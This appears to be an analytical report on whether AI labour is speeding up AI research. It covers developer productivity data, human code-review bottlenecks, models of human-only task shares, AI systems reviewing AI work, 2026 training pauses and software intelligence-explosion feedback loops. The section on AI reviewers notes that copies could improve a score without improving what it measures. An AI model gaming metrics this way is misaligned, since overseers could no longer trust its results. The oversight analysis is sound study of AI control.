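The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of that increase. In the main estimate, using AI made a developer 1.46 times as productive by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, and both estimates were statistically uncertain. Developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces,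 since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Because the company also had more developers, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
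| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures fit the H/h limit closely. If the share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent while the total grew 3.1-fold, the number with a comment grew about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The company approved most of the rest without comment or left them to AI.

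The obvious signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. These measures would probably have revealed a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The researchers say they can't rule out such problems.

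Human review may be recovering elsewhere. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14 per cent. But for 40 per cent of agent-written requests, the only person who looked at the code was the one who had started the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that person counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

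AI-written code doesn't seem to need less human time to review. At the software company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who were willing to review AI-written code if it had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the author's explaining and testing as well. A laboratory could lower h by requiring copies to explain and test their code, but a person would still have to take responsibility for it.

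### From writing code to releasing software

Producing software takes further steps after code is merged. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, from lines of code to releases, which are packaged versions of a program for people to use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately.

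| Output | After adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues say the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release the code. In their model, the figures imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage, making the two much stronger complements than labour and equipment in factories. If AI output and human effort had equal weights in the formula used above for labour and experiments, unlimited AI output would raise total output by only 26 per cent. Their model has several stages, so the 26 per cent only illustrates how severe such a limit could be.

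The same figures could have other causes. Each release may contain more improvements than before, so counting releases would understate the gain. Or much of the extra code may be worth little, and wouldn't have reached a release even with unlimited reviewers. Data from four app marketplaces provide an indirect check on the new software's value. The number of new apps rose on three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

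### Is research easier or harder to check than software?

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, the field where generative AI has advanced furthest. Research needs less review than software in one respect, because a company has to live with every change it merges into its product, while a laboratory can ignore most failed experiments. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, a computer scored every method, so people needed to study only the best.

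But a mistaken finding can be harder to detect than faulty code and can do more damage. A programmer can often test code in minutes and undo a bad change the same day. Checking a finding about training large models may mean repeating an expensive experiment, and until someone repeats it, thousands of copies may build on a false result.

How much human review a mathematical result needs depends on its form. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of one person's working time. With a Lean proof, people need only confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether the result is interesting. OpenAI warned that the results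 without formal proofs could contain errors.

Copies also need human help while they work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. That figure doesn't measure how much time people spent helping, because an intervention may take ten seconds or an hour. A thousand tasks take up 100 hours of human time if each needs six minutes of help, and 1,000 hours if each needs an hour. Waiting for even brief help can also cause a long delay. If an agent gets stuck at six in the evening and nobody answers until nine the next morning, a four-hour task takes 19 hours.

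### What if the human share keeps shrinking?

The 1/s limit rises if s falls as models improve. The economist Karthik Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of inference compute on tasks it can already do, so increasing it is like adding copies. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. As it grows, fewer tasks are left that only people can do, and people can concentrate on those.

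If s is the human-only share of tasks and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't multiply research effort by more than

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If σ is zero, no task can make up for another, and the limit is again 1/s. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ, taken from an existing model of automation, is 0.61. At that value, a human-only share of 10 per cent allows research effort to grow about 370-fold instead of tenfold, because extra automated work partly makes up for a shortage of human work. For example, if a laboratory's staff had little time to decide which analyses were worth running, it could run many more of them on the same data.

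The next table applies his formula to different amounts of AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents on the tasks AI can do. The final column assumes no substitution between tasks.

| Human-only share of tasks | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited | Unlimited, with σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 10% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 370 | 10 |
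| 1% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 | 100 |

When people must do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 100 to 1,000 times the human staff raises research effort by only 6 per cent. When they must do 1 per cent, the same increase raises it more than ninefold. Cheaper copies are therefore worth far more after the human share has fallen. Reducing the human share also helps more when there are many copies. With AI labour only ten times the human staff, cutting that share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes almost no difference, because there are too few copies to do the extra tasks. Diminishing returns to headcount would then limit how much any of these gains speeds up progress.

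To estimate how quickly the human share of the work is falling, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. Across his range of task-length distributions, the figure would be between 30 and 73 per cent. If people now had to do half the work, three doublings at the central estimate would leave them with about 3 per cent. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so at that rate three doublings would take about 13 months.

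In this model, acceleration can sustain itself with fixed chips and human staff only if the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by human-only tasks both more than double each time a laboratory doubles the total research it has ever done. Tadepalli estimates that AI labour would grow 2.1-fold and the ceiling 11-fold, after excluding the part of the horizon's growth that came from additional training compute. With σ at zero and the other figures unchanged, the ceiling would still rise about 2.5-fold.

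The inputs are very uncertain, so he varied them in 200,000 simulations. Both requirements held in 49 per cent of these, though he says this figure is not the probability of an acceleration. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. On this evidence, a laboratory is more likely to be held back by the cost of running copies than by tasks that only people can do.

That conclusion depends heavily on using the length of a task to judge whether AI can do it. Choosing between two research projects may take a director only an hour, yet it may be one of the last jobs a laboratory can hand over. And if a model completes an eight-hour task only half the time, people may still have to check which attempts succeeded, and the time horizon doesn't count that work.

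The human share might also stop falling well above zero, perhaps because a company keeps certain decisions for people. If it stopped at 5 per cent, research effort could reach at most 20 times what people achieve alone if σ is zero, or about 2,200 times if σ is 0.61. Progress could become very fast in the second case, but the acceleration would eventually end if the human staff stayed the same size.

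### Can AI review AI?

If AI can do research, it can presumably do much of the reviewing too. Even an AI reviewer with poor judgement can save people a lot of time. Suppose copies make 10,000 claims a month, of which only 100 are correct, and an AI reviewer approves 90 per cent of the correct claims and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It approves 90 correct claims and 495 wrong ones. Most of the approved claims are wrong, but people have only 585 to check instead of 10,000, which is 94 per cent less work. They miss the ten correct claims that the reviewer rejected.

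The laboratory would need a much better reviewer to do without human checking. Adding more copies as reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 results contain 100 serious flaws, and a single AI reviewer misses 20 of them. If reviewers miss flaws independently, three of them will together miss about one. But if no copy of the model can detect ten of the flaws, those ten will remain however many copies review the results. Results are also more likely to contain flaws of this kind, because the copy that produced the work would have overlooked them too. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggested that using another company's model may not solve this.

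Shared mistakes matter less when something other than a model's opinion can settle the question. Timing a program shows whether it runs faster, and the Lean proof checker can verify a proof, even if the author and the reviewer have the same blind spots. Copies could still prove the wrong statement or improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Questions such as whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion often have no outside check, so the reviewer needs the same judgement that the author may have lacked.

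The software company's experience is encouraging but doesn't settle whether human review could keep up. AI reviewers took over much of the checking without a visible rise in faults, but humans still reviewed many of the changes too. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure how many serious faults each kind of reviewer caught.

People can also audit AI reviewers by checking a random sample of the results those reviewers approve. If people check 300 approved results and find no flaws, they can be 95 per cent confident that the flaw rate among all approved results is below about 1 per cent. A sample of 300 is enough for 10,000 results or 10 million, so the audit doesn't have to grow with the number of copies. But it can reveal only flaws that people can recognise, and it is likely to miss a rare mistake, even one that would do great harm.

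### Pausing research to make it safe

Such mistakes include unsafe behaviour by the models, and companies have already slowed their research because of it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. AI researcher copies need tools to write programs and run experiments, so a pause like this can stop the copies as well as the training of their successors.

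A pause delays more progress when research is faster. If copies made progress ten times as fast, a two-week pause would delay as much progress as researchers used to make in 20 weeks. The 2026 pauses followed particular incidents and covered only part of each company's work, so they don't show how much time safety checks would normally take. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. More copies might build those safeguards sooner, but people would still have to decide whether to trust them.

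## What has happened so far as laboratories added AI labour?

Before AI did much of their work, the leading AI laboratories were already expanding far faster than American biomedicine did during the NIH doubling. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at these companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At 2.5-fold a year, a company of 500 people would grow to more than 3,000 in two years. The NIH budget took five years to double, and the number of senior life-science faculty rose by only 13 per cent in that time. The laboratory estimates cover all staff, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

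Computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew at about the same rate. The capacity of the world's AI chips increased 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Estimates of yearly growth in efficiency range from threefold, for the main stage of training alone, to tenfold, for all the software that goes into a model. On a narrower measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

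The laboratories were also buying chips as they hired, so even if research output seemed to keep pace with headcount, the added staff may not account for all of the growth. If a laboratory's chips grew as fast as the world's and its staff grew 2.5-fold, each employee had about a third more computing power every year, and some of the gain in efficiency came from the extra experiments this allowed.

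Chips also confuse the comparison because some algorithms may pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of (efficiency, training compute) × training compute.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of training compute. Raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips. Nobody would notice this limit while compute kept growing, but a laboratory that added a million copies and no training compute would reach it.

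### What has each doubling of effort achieved?

Cunningham and colleagues deal with part of the problem by counting computing power as research effort. They define

return to research = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort.

Effort's growth rate is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. The calculation uses natural logarithms because these quantities multiply from year to year, so a tripling counts as 1.10 and a tenfold rise as 2.30.

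As an illustration, let labour be one third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and let compute be two thirds and grow 3.3-fold. Then

growth of effort = (1/3 × 0.92) + (2/3 × 1.19) = 1.10,

so research effort triples each year. If efficiency also triples, the return is about 1.0, and each doubling of effort goes with one doubling of efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold, the return is about 2.1.

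The shares are rough, but they hardly affect the answer. If labour and compute each had a share of one half, the two returns would be 1.0 and 2.2. The answer depends much more on the estimate of efficiency growth, which has become less certain since 2024 because companies disclose little about how much compute they use for training.

When progress is steady, this return equals λ ÷ (1 − φ), so it can't separate crowding from ideas getting harder to find. It can also mislead during a sudden surge. Suppose AI copies take up 5 per cent of spending and their number grows a hundredfold in a year, while the other inputs grow as before. In natural-log terms, effort then grows by about 1.28 instead of 1.10. If efficiency still triples, the measured return drops to 0.86, even if the copies' work will improve the next model.

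### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI labour. It rates its research and development on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

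Anthropic calculated these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Outsiders may eventually be able to check them. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. A month after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still quoted the August figure.

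Anthropic also reports that Claude's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, as Chan and colleagues note. The number of lines merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. However, lines of code are a poor guide to finished work. On GitHub, Demirer and colleagues found a 17-fold increase in lines but only a 1.3-fold increase in releases. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

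OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", based on what Fortune (2026) describes as the company's own metrics. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

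### Has research become faster?

A company can hand a lot of its work to AI without speeding up much. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads were 26 per cent of working hours, and Claude did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it leads.

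Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

That is a small gain for so many agents. Anthropic alone has about three times as many agents as all the leading laboratories together have employees. Suppose Anthropic has 3,000 researchers and engineers (an invented figure) and each of its 30,000 agents does as much as one of them. Research effort would be 11 times what the people could supply alone, and with λ at 0.5 research would go 3.3 times as fast. For the gain to stay below twofold, each agent could be worth at most 0.3 of a researcher, or 0.1 if λ were 1. Agents could be worth more than this if a shortage of experimental compute or human attention is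 holding them back.

Staff surveys give higher numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview included a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

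Tests show that AI models have improved at research tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), AI systems in 2024 could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the papers in a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and 15 months later they had reached its ceiling. Anthropic also had people and models choose between possible next steps in AI research. Mythos Preview beat the people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 had won half the time. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests of what a model can do may not reflect how much AI has automated research in practice.

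### A look at the models themselves

If AI labour had greatly accelerated research, new models should be improving faster. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scored 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. The best score began to rise nearly twice as fast in the spring of 2024, but that was almost a year before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code.

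The index would reveal only a large acceleration in research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 15 points when its effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows tenfold. If efficiency triples each year, it adds about 7 points a year. If AI labour doubled the pace of research, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and the index would rise by another 7 points a year, which would be hard to miss. If research went only 20 per cent faster, the index would rise by an extra 1.4 points a year, too little to stand out from the normal variation.

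The index is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that research is faster but not twice as fast. But it is a weak test of the latest changes, because a model released in September reflects research done months earlier, when Claude led much less of the work. Pauses in training may also have slowed progress in the summer. METR's time horizon can't show how much the latest changes have sped up research either, because METR measured Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest its current tasks can measure.

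### How can this surge feed itself?

A surge of AI researchers, unlike a surge of human ones, can enlarge itself, because better software lets the same chips run more copies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show how this feedback can lead to opposite outcomes. Their simplest example starts with one AI copy that does all the research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest discoveries are gone, but two copies are now writing them.

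| Doubling of efficiency | Copies at work | Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, even though the number of copies keeps growing, but it accelerates if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many. If that acceleration continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months. Real software would approach some physical limit before then, and the return to research would fall.

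Revenue creates another loop, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But the laboratories currently finance most of their spending with outside investment, so their budgets also depend on what investors expect. The revenue loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building chips and data centres.

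### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an acceleration is self-sustaining, with no need for more people or chips, if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 comes from the relationship between effective compute and the index, and means that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to keep itself going with a return of 1, each index point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency makes models good enough to raise effort by about 1 per cent, which produces another 1 per cent improvement in efficiency.

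The percentage refers to total research effort, which includes people, copies and experimental compute, and not to the share of code that AI writes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this standard, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025, when the benefits of AI to engineers were uncertain and possibly zero. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was correct and built up over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

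Even at 9 per cent, the loop would have a noticeable effect. A 1 per cent improvement in efficiency would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 per cent including the initial 1 per cent. As METR's review points out, AI research could accelerate substantially before AI has fully automated it.

But 9 per cent is probably too high for the past average. If AI made workers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in METR's survey, the gain was 2 to 4 per cent per point. The fourfold figure also describes people's work, which is only one input to research. With labour at a third of research effort, making people 9 per cent more productive raises the total by about 3 per cent.

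The average could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues observe that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. The index gives some reason to prefer the lower estimate of efficiency growth. A rise of 15 points a year implies that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024, so efficiency would have grown only two- to threefold. If training compute has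 grown more slowly since then, efficiency must have grown faster.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and copies can improve only one of them. If they make it ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. However much further they improve it, the run can't become more than twice as efficient until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making existing models run faster, and least in designing new models.

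### What if AI did all the research?

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the loop's strength, but they consider a later stage, when AI can do every research task. Extra efficiency would then add to the whole research workforce, whereas today it helps with only part of the work. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough after full automation.

They use r for the number of times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. If r is above one, progress accelerates. In the example above, r is about 0.6 in the case that slows down and 1.7 in the case that speeds up. For evidence, they compare past software improvements with the growth of the research behind them.

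| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition figure could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable, because it compares efficiency gains of 28 per cent a year with growth of 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate because these measures miss some improvements, such as better training after the main run and new abilities. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

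Most of that evidence comes from years when computing power was growing, and Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of people. Measuring effort this way would raise the return in the earlier illustration from 1.0 to 1.2, because chips grew faster than staff. They also suggest that each increase in computing power gave researchers a new set of easy discoveries, which a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would not get. To account for fixed computing power, they lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

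Later estimates are similar. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. It also gives a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

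The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *How quick and big* relies heavily on the same historical analysis as Eth and Davidson. Its model also leaves out human bottlenecks and sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute at one, a value that Whitfill and Wu's data neither confirm nor rule out. If research reached a parallelisation ceiling, an r estimated from years when the field was below it would be too high.

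Even with r below one, software could improve a lot at first. Suppose AI takes over all research at a time when software is doubling every month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think that may be roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today with the help of new chips.
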